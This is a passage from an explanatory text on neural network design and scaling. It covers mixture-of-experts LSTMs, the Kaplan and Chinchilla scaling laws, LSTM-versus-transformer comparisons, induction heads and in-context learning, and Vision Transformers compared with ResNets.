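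Earlier neural language models were therefore mostly much smaller, especially without counting their word tables. GPT-2's layers had about ten times as many parameters as the largest LSTM layers, and GPT-3's had over a thousand times as many. The count-based model had more than twenty times as many parameters as GPT-2, but its perplexity was 52.9, worse than the 48.2 of an LSTM with a fortieth of its parameters.

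### A recurrent model with 137 billion parameters

Shazeer and colleagues found a way to add parameters to an LSTM without adding much computation. They put a mixture-of-experts layer between two LSTM layers. Each expert was a small feed-forward network with about a million parameters, and a gating network chose which experts would process each word:

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} G(x)_i \, E_i(x)$$

Here x is the vector for the current word, E_i is expert i and G(x)_i is its weight. The gating network scores all the experts and gives a weight of zero to all but the top four, in the same way as the attention mask, so the computer can skip the rest. Without a correction, the gating network tends to pick the same few experts, which then train faster and get picked even more. To counter this, Shazeer and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalised uneven use.

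"Outrageously Large Neural Networks" (2017) reported results for a series of LSTMs with mixture-of-experts layers, trained on 100 billion words of news, all with about 8 million multiplications per word. Perplexity improved up to 65,536 experts, or 68 billion parameters, where it was 39 per cent lower than that of a plain LSTM with the same computation. It got worse at 131,072 experts, or 137 billion parameters, possibly because each expert saw too little of the data. The larger models gained much less when they were trained on only 10 billion words.

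Recurrent language models did not lack parameters. The 68-billion-parameter model had over 40 times as many as GPT-2, but it used only about four million of its expert parameters for each word. GPT-2 uses all of its parameters for every token, which takes about 180 times as many multiplications as the recurrent model needed per word. More computation per word also improved recurrent models. On the 0.8-billion-word benchmark, a model with 4.3 billion parameters and 8.9 million multiplications per word reached a perplexity of 34.1 after ten passes over the data. A model with nearly the same number of parameters and 16 times the computation reached 28.0.

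Mixtures of experts also work in transformers, and Google's Switch transformer reached 1.7 trillion parameters in 2021. The total number of parameters in such a model is a poor guide to the computation needed to run it. Comparing the LSTM and transformer designs requires scaling both on the same text.

### Loss as a function of size

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the loss of a transformer depends on its size. Their team, mostly at OpenAI, trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text, usually with a context of 1,024 tokens. They left the word and position tables out of the parameter count N, because this made the trend much cleaner. When data were plentiful and training ran close to completion, the loss followed a power law:

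$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad N_c \approx 8.8 \times 10^{13}$$

The exponent, 0.076, measures how fast loss falls as the model grows. On a graph with both axes logarithmic, the law is a straight line and the exponent is its steepness. The constant N_c depends on the text and its tokenization, so it has no deeper meaning.

Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.84. The formula gives a loss of 2.74 for 150 million parameters and 2.30 for 1.5 billion, which raises the geometric mean probability of the correct token from 6.4 to 10 per cent. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. Returns diminish, but at a constant rate that Kaplan and colleagues could measure on small models.

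Kaplan et al. (2020) found similar power laws for data and compute. Loss scaled as the amount of data to the power −0.095 when data were the limit, and as compute to the power −0.050 when they chose the best model size for each compute budget. They had no theory to explain the exponents, and they noted that the laws must eventually fail because text can't be predicted perfectly.

At a given N, the shape of the model hardly affected the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design. Only models with a single layer or extreme proportions deviated significantly from the trend. A 3 per cent difference in loss still matters, since by the formula above it equals the effect of a 1.5-fold change in N, but it is small compared with the effect of the million-fold range of sizes Kaplan and colleagues covered.

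*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) gives a reason to expect that a model's shape, its balance of width and depth, matters in some cases. The paper solves a simplified model, attention without softmax, that learns to fit linear relationships from examples in its context. Width and depth contribute separate terms to its loss. When every problem had inputs with the same statistics, one layer was enough for long contexts. When the statistics changed from problem to problem, more layers helped. The best shape in this model therefore depends on the data, and that dependence may be weak for web text.

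### Where the LSTM fell behind

Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs on the same text with the same context length, and compared the loss at each position. LSTMs did as well as transformers of the same size on tokens near the start of the context, but worse on later tokens.

This is what one would expect if the LSTM's fixed-size summary were the problem. The largest LSTMs that Jozefowicz and colleagues trained carried about 18,000 numbers from one word to the next, however long the text was. A transformer of GPT-2's size keeps a key and a value for every earlier token in every layer, which makes 1.5 million numbers after ten tokens and 138 million after 900. Early in a text, the LSTM's summary can hold everything relevant. Later, the LSTM has to discard information that may turn out to be useful, while the transformer can still look up any earlier token. Experiments on repeated sequences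 suggest that transformers use this access partly to copy from earlier text.

The result also fits the translation experiments, in which a good recurrent translator handled long-distance agreement about as well as the transformer. A 50-token sentence lies entirely within the part of the context where Kaplan and colleagues found little difference. The 2016 news benchmark could not have revealed such a gap either, because its sentences were shuffled.

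Kaplan and colleagues' comparison does not prove that the LSTM's summary is too small. An LSTM may have room for the information but not learn to keep it because of shrinking gradients. Kaplan and colleagues also say little about how carefully they tuned the LSTMs, whereas four of them worked on an optimised transformer implementation.

Transformers' loss fell steadily with position in the context, and it fell faster in larger models. However, even modest-sized transformers trained with a context of only eight tokens beat the largest 1,024-token models on the very first tokens, since they could use all their parameters for short-range patterns.

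### Two comparisons of steepness

If an LSTM were worse than a transformer by a constant factor, a company could compensate by buying more chips. But if its loss falls more slowly as compute increases, its disadvantage grows with scale. Two later studies directly measured how this gap changes.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained a modern transformer and an LSTM on the same web text. They subtracted the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have and which they estimated at 1.9. The remaining loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.093 for the transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. At these rates, halving the remaining loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute for the transformer and about 31,000 times as much for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a total loss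 of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

They also tested a transformer without four of the improvements made since 2017. Its exponent was 0.089, close to that of the modern version. The later improvements therefore mostly saved a constant factor, and the switch from LSTM to transformer changed the exponent.

These experiments were small. The transformers had at most 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 20.5 million, and the texts were only 128 tokens long. The LSTMs had a single layer, because two layers did worse. Gundlach and colleagues passed the gradient back through only 32 steps at a time, a setting taken mostly from a 2017 recipe, which may have made it harder for the LSTMs to learn long-range patterns. Extrapolated to the compute of leading models in 2023, the transformer's advantage comes to a factor of 352, but this number is sensitive to the gap between the two exponents. When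 Gundlach and colleagues changed that gap by 25 per cent in either direction, their estimate of total progress since the LSTM fell from 3,360 to 485 or rose to 35,860.

Droppo and Elibol, at Amazon, found the same pattern in speech. They cut 23,000 hours of English voice commands into 100 short frames per second and trained networks to predict the next ten frames from the earlier ones. The two designs had the same input and output modules and differed only in the layers between them, which were either LSTM or transformer layers. They chose the best ratio of depth to width for each design separately.

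The loss curves for transformers and LSTMs levelled off towards the same irreducible loss, which suggests that this floor comes from the audio and not from the network. The loss above the floor fell with the 0.197 power of compute for transformers and the 0.167 power for LSTMs, so halving it took 34 times as much compute with a transformer and 64 times as much with an LSTM.

In the speech experiments, the LSTM was better at small sizes, as the theory of built-in assumptions predicts. This is cleaner evidence for the theory than the text experiments, where the transformer was ahead at every size. Both studies compared modest models against the classic LSTM, and better settings might have narrowed the gap.

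### Hoffmann's correction

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more data. They recommended using most of it to increase model size. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about 5.5 times as large and train it on 1.8 times as much text. Developers roughly followed this approach. GPT-3 and Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, were both trained on 300 billion tokens.

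Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. One of their three methods of analysis fitted a formula with separate terms for model size N and the number of training tokens D:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the irreducible loss, the second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is due to limited training. The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

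Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, because each token costs two operations per parameter on the way forward through the network and about four on the way back. With a fixed budget C, a larger N therefore means a smaller D. Substituting D = C/(6N) and setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the best division:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

If α and β were equal, this would simplify to D/N = (B/A)^(1/α). The budget C drops out, so the best number of tokens per parameter would be the same at every scale, and N and D would both grow with the square root of compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter corresponds to an exponent of about 0.35 and a B 2.85 times A. The fitted α and β are close but not equal. Across the three methods, the best N grew with the 0.46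 to 0.50 power of compute, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.73.

The fitted formula shows what was wrong with the models of the time, and the last two columns apply it to three of them. Its constants were fitted to DeepMind's data, so they are only a rough guide for GPT-3.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
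| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Gopher's limited size added very little to its loss, while its limited training text added five times as much. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla to test their prediction, using about the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent, against 60.0 for Gopher and 43.9 for GPT-3. Chinchilla also had a slightly different optimiser and tokenizer, and Hoffmann and colleagues had only these two comparable runs at large scale. But *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) notes that other groups have also found that data and parameters should grow at about the same rate.

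Later work traced the disagreement to details of method. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustments that training makes to the parameters, and it normally shrinks towards the end of a run. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that Kaplan's team used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model. The loss measured partway through such a run is higher than the loss of a run planned to end there, so the shorter runs looked worse than they should have. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) recovered a law close to Kaplan's by copying his schedule, including a long warm-up phase, and leaving the output layer out of the parameter count. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also attributes part of the gap to Kaplan's exclusion of the word tables, which make up a large share of a small model.

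Different formulas also make the exponents look further apart than they are. Kaplan's law has no irreducible loss, so its exponent describes the fall in total loss rather than in the part above a floor. If the floor is 1.7 and the loss drops from 3.0 to 2.7, the total falls by 10 per cent but the part above the floor falls by 23 per cent. Extending Kaplan's law to 175 billion parameters gives a loss of 1.60, below the floors of 1.7 to 1.9 that most later studies fitted on other text. This suggests the law could not have held much further.

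Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting the mistaken balance was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute at 2023 scale, about a hundredth of the gain they estimate for the change from LSTM to transformer.

### How developers size models now

A ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but developers also pay to run the model, and that cost grows with the number of parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models far above the ratio as deliberately overtrained, to get a small model that is cheap to use. According to *More Compute Is What You Need* (2024), recent models, particularly Llama 3, have trained on about ten times as many tokens as Hoffmann's rule recommends. The largest version, Llama 3.1 405B, was closer to the rule, with about 37 tokens per parameter.

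The formula shows why overtraining is attractive. A model with an eighth of Chinchilla's parameters, 8.75 billion, would reach the same loss after about 20 trillion tokens. Training it would take 1.8 times as much compute as Chinchilla, but each use would take an eighth as much. For a model that millions of people use, the compute saved in use soon exceeds the extra spent on training. This estimate relies on a fit to smaller runs and assumes that 20 trillion tokens of equally good text exist.

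### Predictable returns and the best curve

Scaling laws helped make the case for spending large sums on training because they made progress predictable, but this predictability was not unique to transformers. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu reported power laws in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), only months after the transformer paper appeared. Their experiments used about 50 years of GPU time and covered translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Their translation model was an LSTM with attention, and its error fell with the 0.128 power of the amount of data.

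Hestness and colleagues concluded from this that a company has more control over its progress when it collects data and buys computers than when it searches for better designs, which often depends on "unreliable epiphany". With a measured curve, the company can estimate what an improvement will cost before paying for it. This matters most for the largest models, which, as Hoffmann and colleagues observe, developers can usually afford to train only once. Developers can first do a few cheap runs on small models to estimate roughly what loss the large one will reach.

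Hoffmann and colleagues say that researchers trained larger and larger models after Kaplan's result because they expected better performance. That is good evidence about researchers' plans, but not about what persuaded executives and investors. The scaling laws also predict only loss, while buyers pay for what a model can do. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth decline in loss could hide abrupt changes in those abilities.

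A company could have planned around an LSTM's curve in the same way. A power law fitted the LSTM's results very well in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, and Droppo and Elibol's LSTMs followed one too. The separate claim that the transformer has the best curve rests on the differences in steepness in text and speech. Hestness and colleagues had found that better designs lowered the error but left the steepness unchanged, so a steeper curve seems to be rare. The two later studies support the transformer's advantage over the classic LSTM, but not over every possible design.

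A company with a reliable scaling curve for one design has a reason to stay with it. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the field took years to find the best way to scale transformers, and they found very little research on scaling LSTMs. A rival design therefore starts with worse settings and no track record, and small trials may not reveal its strengths. A company that compared only small speech models in 2021 would have kept the LSTM. Small trials could now lead a company to reject a design that improves faster with scale than the transformer, which is one reason the modern recurrent models that have reopened the comparison need tests at large scale.

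## Continuing repeated sequences of arbitrary tokens

Kaplan and colleagues found that the transformer predicted tokens late in the context better than the LSTM did, but it is impossible to tell from ordinary web text how the transformer used the extra context. Random tokens can be used to test one possibility, that it copies from earlier in the context. An experimenter draws a random sequence, writes it out twice, and tests the model's predictions in the second copy. If the first copy contains "7 K Q" and the second has reached "7 K", the correct next token is Q. Knowledge of language does not help, and the model cannot have memorised the sequence, because it did not exist during training. In the first copy, the lowest average loss a model with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens can achieve is ln 65,536, or about 11.1. In the second copy, the loss can fall almost to zero if the model can find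 the earlier "7 K" and copy what followed it.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argue in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that transformers continue repeated sequences using a pair of attention heads in different layers. The same group at Anthropic had found the mechanism in 2021 by analyzing the parameters of a small two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers. They named the second head an induction head, by analogy with inductive reasoning, where we infer that B will probably follow A because it did before.

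### Two heads in two layers

In the text "7 K Q 7 K", an attention head in the first layer gives nearly all its weight to the position just before each token. It adds information from that position to the token's vector, so each vector also encodes the preceding token.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 7 | K | Q | 7 | K |
| Record of the token before it | none | 7 | K | Q | 7 |
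| Does the record match the current token, K? | no | no | yes | no | no |

The induction head, in the second layer, makes its query from the token at position 5, which is K. It makes its keys from the records, not from the tokens. Only position 3 has a record of K, so only position 3 gets a high score. If the score is 8 there and 0 elsewhere, softmax gives position 3 a weight of 99.9 per cent. The value at position 3 contains the token Q, so the head's output raises the probability of Q as the next token. After Q is added to the sequence, the same computation finds the record of Q at position 4 and predicts 7. The model can repeat a whole passage this way.

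The head works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. In a longer text, though, the right position needs a larger lead in score to get the same weight. With 1,000 positions, and the same scores of 8 for the right position and 0 for the others, it gets only 75 per cent of the weight.

A single attention layer cannot do this, because a head computes each score from only the vectors at two positions. In the first layer, the vector at position 3 contains Q, and the vector at position 5 contains K. As *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, these two initially share no information, so the score between them would be the same if Q had come after some other token. A one-layer head could match the second K with the first, but it would then copy K. If every repeat had the same length, a head could attend a fixed number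 of places back, but the length varies. One-layer models do learn to copy earlier tokens that often follow the current one in ordinary text, but this does not help when the tokens are random.

Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second route in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds the previous K and passes its position forward, and a later head attends to the token right after that K. This also takes two layers.

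### The evidence from 2022

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, from one-layer models to one with 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning, meaning any improvement in prediction that comes from the context without a change to the parameters, by subtracting the loss at the 500th token from the loss at the 50th.

Until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, this difference was less than 0.15 nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. It rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion tokens and stayed there for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 means the correct token gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The final difference was about the same in a two-layer model as in the largest one.

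Induction heads appeared in the same period of training. Olsson and colleagues identified them by testing whether each head, given repeated random sequences, attended to the correct position and made the token there more likely. The change produced a visible bump in the loss curve, 1 to 2 per cent of the way through training for the large models. One-layer models developed no induction heads and gained little from context.

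Predictions for individual tokens changed as they would if the models were copying. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. General progress in training would be unlikely to cause this decline.

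This evidence is only correlational, and some other mechanism could have formed at the same time. Olsson and colleagues note that large models may develop many kinds of cooperating heads in this window, with induction heads being only the easiest to detect. They therefore ran two kinds of intervention on small models.

The first made induction easier. In a modified design, the key at each position j could include part of the previous position's key:

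$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

Here α is a learned number for each head, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The mixture does what the first-layer head would do, so one layer should be enough. One-layer models with this change developed the gain from context that they had lacked, and two-layer models developed it earlier in training.

In the second intervention, Olsson and colleagues removed heads from trained models. In small models without feed-forward layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all the gain from context. They did not run this test on their full-scale models, which have more heads and need more compute per test. They rated their own evidence as follows, where "small" means one to six layers.

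| Claim | Small, no feed-forward parts | Small, with feed-forward parts | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads cause some of the gain from context | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads cause most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

### What later work confirmed and revised

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the causal evidence for exact copying to larger models. Silencing every induction head in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters reduced the two smaller models to chance on synthetic token sequences and made the largest perform much worse. Silencing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect.

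Copying does not depend on induction heads alone. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports induction heads in all eight small open models tested. Removing the strongest head reduced copying, but removing the feed-forward part of the same layer reduced it by a similar amount or more.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that models with 7 to 8 billion parameters have two ways of copying. Some attention heads copy the next token, while others copy the meaning of a whole word. The test prompts contained a list of ten words followed by the start of a second list, which was either a copy or a translation of the first. Removing the token-copying heads left Llama 2 unable to copy nonsense but still able to translate, while removing the word-copying heads hurt translation but not exact copying. Three of the four models behaved this way, and the results for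 Pythia were less clear. When asked to repeat a short Python loop, a Llama 3 model without its 32 strongest token-copying heads wrote an equivalent one-line expression instead.

The largest revision concerns the 2022 measure of in-context learning. Many people use the term more narrowly, for the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested this ability in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, using prompts with ten solved examples and a new case. Accuracy depended mostly on function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task. Adding that output to a run with scrambled examples is usually enough to make the model perform the task.

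In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt accuracy no more than removing random heads, as long as the function-vector heads stayed. On the 2022 measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads, although less clearly so in the largest models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same division in three newer models. The damage from removing induction heads also grew with position in the text, while the damage from removing function-vector heads levelled off.

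Yin and Steinhardt noticed that many function-vector heads began as induction heads. In the Pythia models, which have public snapshots from throughout training, induction heads emerged around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. They speculated that learning to copy helped the models later learn tasks from examples.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained two models of a billion parameters on the same 41.7 billion tokens. To remove the incentive to copy, they masked from one model's loss every token that completed a pair already seen in the context, 31.7 per cent of the total. After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7 per cent of the time and the masked model 13.3 per cent. A control with as many tokens masked at random scored 93.5 per cent.

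The masked model still learned tasks from examples, such as naming the capital of a country. On 34 tasks that require more than extracting the answer from the prompt, it averaged 19.5 per cent, against 20.6 for the ordinary model. When the answer never happened to appear in the examples, the masked model averaged 22.1 per cent and the ordinary model 15.1. The stepping-stone idea therefore looks doubtful, though the main comparison used only one training run per condition. The 2022 measure rose suddenly only in the ordinary model, and the jump disappeared once Şahin and colleagues excluded tokens that copying could predict, so the abrupt gain of 2022 was mostly in exact copying.

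### Inferring the rule behind a sequence

Transformers can also infer patterns less obvious than repetition from arbitrary symbols. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, generated sequences with Markov chains. The probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current symbol in a chain of order 1, and on the last three symbols in a chain of order 3. With an alphabet of three symbols, the table of probabilities has 3 rows for order 1 and 27 for order 3.

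Each training sequence contained 300 symbols generated from a new random table, with its order chosen at random as 1 or 3. The transformer had six layers and a width of 192. Because no table was reused, the model could not memorise them and had to learn to estimate the table from the current sequence.

Any order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain in which many rows are the same, so a model could use order-3 counts for every sequence. On an order-1 sequence, that would use the data inefficiently, because 300 symbols give about 11 observations for each of the 27 order-3 rows but 100 for each of the 3 order-1 rows. After training, the transformer's predictions matched the order-1 counts on order-1 sequences and the order-3 counts on order-3 sequences.

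Deora and colleagues explain this with Bayesian statistics. For a sequence X of T symbols from an alphabet of V, the evidence for order s is approximately

$$\log p(X \mid s) \approx \log \hat{p}_s(X) - \frac{V^s(V-1)}{2}\log T$$

The first term is the log-probability of the sequence under the best-fitting table of order s, and the second is a penalty for the size of the table. With three symbols, the penalty is nine times as large for order 3 as for order 1. On an order-1 sequence, both tables fit about equally well, so the order-1 table has the better score because its penalty is smaller. On an order-3 sequence, the order-3 table fits better by an amount that grows in proportion to T, while the penalty grows only with the logarithm of T, so the order-3 table has the better score once the sequence is long enough.

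The transformer preferred the simpler rule because of the mix of chains it was trained on. When Deora and colleagues trained a transformer only on order-3 chains, it did not switch to order-1 counts on order-1 sequences. Another, trained on chains of orders 1 and 3, treated order-4 sequences as order 3.

An induction head needs little change to produce such counts. Deora and colleagues prove that two attention layers can output the whole order-1 table. The first layer again records each symbol's predecessor. A second-layer head then spreads its weight equally over all positions whose recorded predecessor is, for example, K. If Q followed K three times and 7 followed it once, the weighted average is three quarters Q and one quarter 7, which is the table's estimated row for K.

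LSTMs learned the same skill, but they needed much more capacity than transformers to identify the right order consistently. LSTMs may have trouble learning to update the right count at each step, whereas a transformer can keep the sequence unchanged and count the matches when it needs them. The fixed-size summary is probably not the cause, since an order-3 predictor has to keep only 27 × 3, or 81, counts. These were small networks with three symbols, so the result is weak evidence of how large the difference would be on text.

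### A learned operation that attention makes cheap

Transformers learn to continue repeated sequences during training. They have no induction heads at the start, and Şahin and colleagues prevented most of the copying by changing the loss without changing the architecture. But the attention formula already provides the necessary operations, because its dot products can match tokens and its weighted average can copy them. Training has to find only a few matrices that fit together, and these then work for any tokens at any distance within attention's reach.

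A recurrent network has to store a sequence before it can repeat it. A random token from a vocabulary of 65,536 carries 16 bits, so the network's state must hold 16,000 bits to repeat 1,000 of them. *Transformers are SSMs* (2024) gives the state's finite capacity as the reason recurrent models struggle with look-up tasks such as finding a number in a phone book.

Some models can also do this without attention. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) compares designs on associative recall, in which a model sees pairs of tokens and must later supply the partner of one of them. Transformers and a linear-time design called Based succeeded fully, the linear-time designs Mamba and DeltaNet came close, and H3 and Hyena failed. Mamba performed induction through a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it and so probably serves the same function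 as the first-layer head. According to *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026), Mamba needs longer contexts than transformers before induction emerges.

### Matching and copying as an assumption

One can object that this is also an inductive bias, since attention makes matching and copying easier to learn than most operations. On this view, the transformer did well on text partly because this bias happened to suit text. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, found that about 60 per cent of the tokens in a popular collection of training text had already appeared in the preceding 4,000 or so tokens.

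If the bias is real, copying should appear early in training and be hard to unlearn. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models copy an example when the prompt's rules call for something else. Each prompt defined endings for four properties of made-up words, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then gave "zud-or-um" for one big zud and asked for many big wugs. The rules give "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the nearest example gives "wug-or-um". Of 17 models, six strongly favoured the copied answer, eight favoured the rule and three were in between. Between 336 and 630 billion tokens into the training of one of them, OLMo-2-7B, the requested property began to influence the answer more than the nearest example did. Accuracy did not rise above chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens.

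This fits a preference for copying, but it does not show where that preference comes from. Repetitive training text could explain all the evidence as well as the architecture could, and extra training on documents that defined endings and then used them was enough to reverse the preferred answer. A similar doubt applies to Deora and colleagues' test of GPT-4. Given examples that fitted two rules, GPT-4 followed the simpler one, but that rule was to copy the first digit of the input.

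The objection is fair, but attention's assumption is looser than the ones in earlier designs. A convolutional filter fixes which positions a layer can combine, whereas attention makes one kind of comparison easy and still lets heads learn others, as those that became function-vector heads did. The assumption also helps much less with tasks that need a running state, which recurrent networks learn from less data.

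Plain transformers copy less well than the mechanism suggests. Godey and Artzi trained a transformer with 1.7 billion parameters and tested it on random sequences of 1,024 tokens, each repeated once. Its loss on the second copy was 13.8, worse than the 10.8 it would have got by guessing uniformly. They then added a component that selects an earlier position and copies its token, and let the model mix this with its ordinary prediction. Models with this addition copied almost perfectly, developed far fewer induction heads, and reached the ordinary model's final loss on web text 1.25 times as fast.

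A stronger built-in assumption about copying therefore still helped at 1.7 billion parameters, the largest size that Godey and Artzi trained. They attribute most of the benefit to a side effect of the copying component, which gives the gradient a second path. A transformer's final layer turns a vector of perhaps 2,000 numbers into scores for a much larger vocabulary, and most of the gradient is lost on the way back through it. When they blocked the second path, most of the benefit disappeared. Models that read single bytes, with a vocabulary of only 257, gained nothing from the copying component.

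## Image recognition without convolution

Transformers may do well on text simply because it suits operations they tend to learn, such as copying from earlier tokens. Images are a harder test because transformers had to beat convolutional networks, whose assumptions about neighbouring pixels and repeated patterns clearly suit photographs. Most convolutional networks also use later layers to process coarser versions of the picture. Without these coarser versions, a network with three-by-three filters would need 112 layers before one output could depend on both edges of an image 224 pixels wide. Convolution has no built-in way to handle rotation, but this matters more for molecules than for photographs.

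### Patches as tokens

Dosovitskiy and others at Google dropped most of these assumptions in the Vision Transformer (ViT), which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. They changed the ordinary transformer as little as possible. The model cuts an image of H by W pixels into square patches P pixels wide, and each patch becomes one token. The number of tokens is

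$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2}$$

so an image of 224 × 224 pixels with 16 × 16 patches gives 50,176 / 256, or 196 tokens. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, for the red, green and blue values of its pixels, and one learned matrix turns them into the token's vector. The model then adds a learned vector for each of the 196 positions and puts an extra token at the front. A standard transformer encoder processes the whole sequence, and the classifier reads only the final vector of the extra token.

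The patches keep the computation manageable. If every pixel were a token, each attention head would have to score 2.5 billion pairs, compared with about 38,000 for 196 patches.

Some of convolution's assumptions about images remain. Pixels within a patch always enter the network together, and every patch goes through the same matrices. But the position vectors start out with no information about the grid. In a picture 14 patches wide, patch 15 lies directly below patch 1, and the model has to learn this from examples. After training, nearby patches had similar position vectors, and so did patches in the same row or column. In the lowest layers, some attention heads attended mostly to nearby patches, much as a convolutional filter does, while others attended to most of the image.

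### The crossover between 1 million and 300 million images

Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained the same models on three collections of labelled images. ImageNet has 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. Its larger version, ImageNet-21k, has 14 million in about 21,000 classes, and JFT-300M, a private Google collection, has 303 million in 18,000 classes. They then briefly trained each model further on ImageNet and measured how often its top prediction was correct on the validation images.

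The convolutional network in the comparison comes from *Big Transfer (BiT)*, by Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019). They had trained a ResNet, the standard convolutional network with residual connections, on the same three collections. It had 152 layers, four times the usual width, and 928 million parameters.

| Pretraining images | ViT-Base (86 million parameters) | ViT-Large (307 million) | ViT-Huge (632 million) | BiT ResNet (928 million) |
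|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 77.91 | 76.53 | – | 81.30 |
| 14 million | 83.97 | 85.15 | 85.13 | 85.39 |
| 303 million | 84.15 | 87.12 | 88.04 | 87.54 |

On the smallest collection, the large transformer scored 4.8 percentage points below the ResNet. It also scored below the smaller transformer, a sign of overfitting, where a model memorises its training pictures instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. With 14 million images, the large transformer and the ResNet were nearly level, and with 303 million, ViT-Huge was ahead.

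The transformers' lead is small and depends a little on the settings. The transformers in the table were given images 384 pixels wide, and the ResNet was given images 480 pixels wide. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues raised the resolution to about 512 and averaged the parameters over the last part of training, ViT-Large reached 87.76 per cent and ViT-Huge 88.55. The transformer's lead with large training sets was therefore much smaller than its deficit with small ones. The models differed more in pretraining compute, with ViT-Huge taking 2,500 core-days on Google's TPU chips and the ResNet taking 9,900.

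The three collections differ in their labels as well as their size, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained on random subsets of JFT-300M, changing only the amount of data. They compared pairs of models that need similar amounts of compute to run. A small ViT did much worse than a 50-layer ResNet on 9 million images but better on 90 million or more, and a larger pair showed the same pattern. This is cleaner evidence for the crossover than the comparison across the three collections.

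"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" also tested hybrids, which put a small convolutional network in front of the transformer. After about 10²⁰ operations of training, one hybrid reached 84.90 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 84.15 per cent for a pure transformer trained with twice the compute. At about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, the advantage had disappeared, and a hybrid and a pure transformer both scored 87.12 per cent.

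Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". They also found that transformers needed two to four times less compute than ResNets to reach the same average accuracy. Both results fit the theory that a correct built-in assumption reduces the data a model needs but stops helping once data are plentiful. The stronger claim that convolution's assumptions become a handicap at scale depends on ResNets being representative of convolutional networks, and several later experiments suggest they weren't.

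### Other ways to supply the missing assumptions

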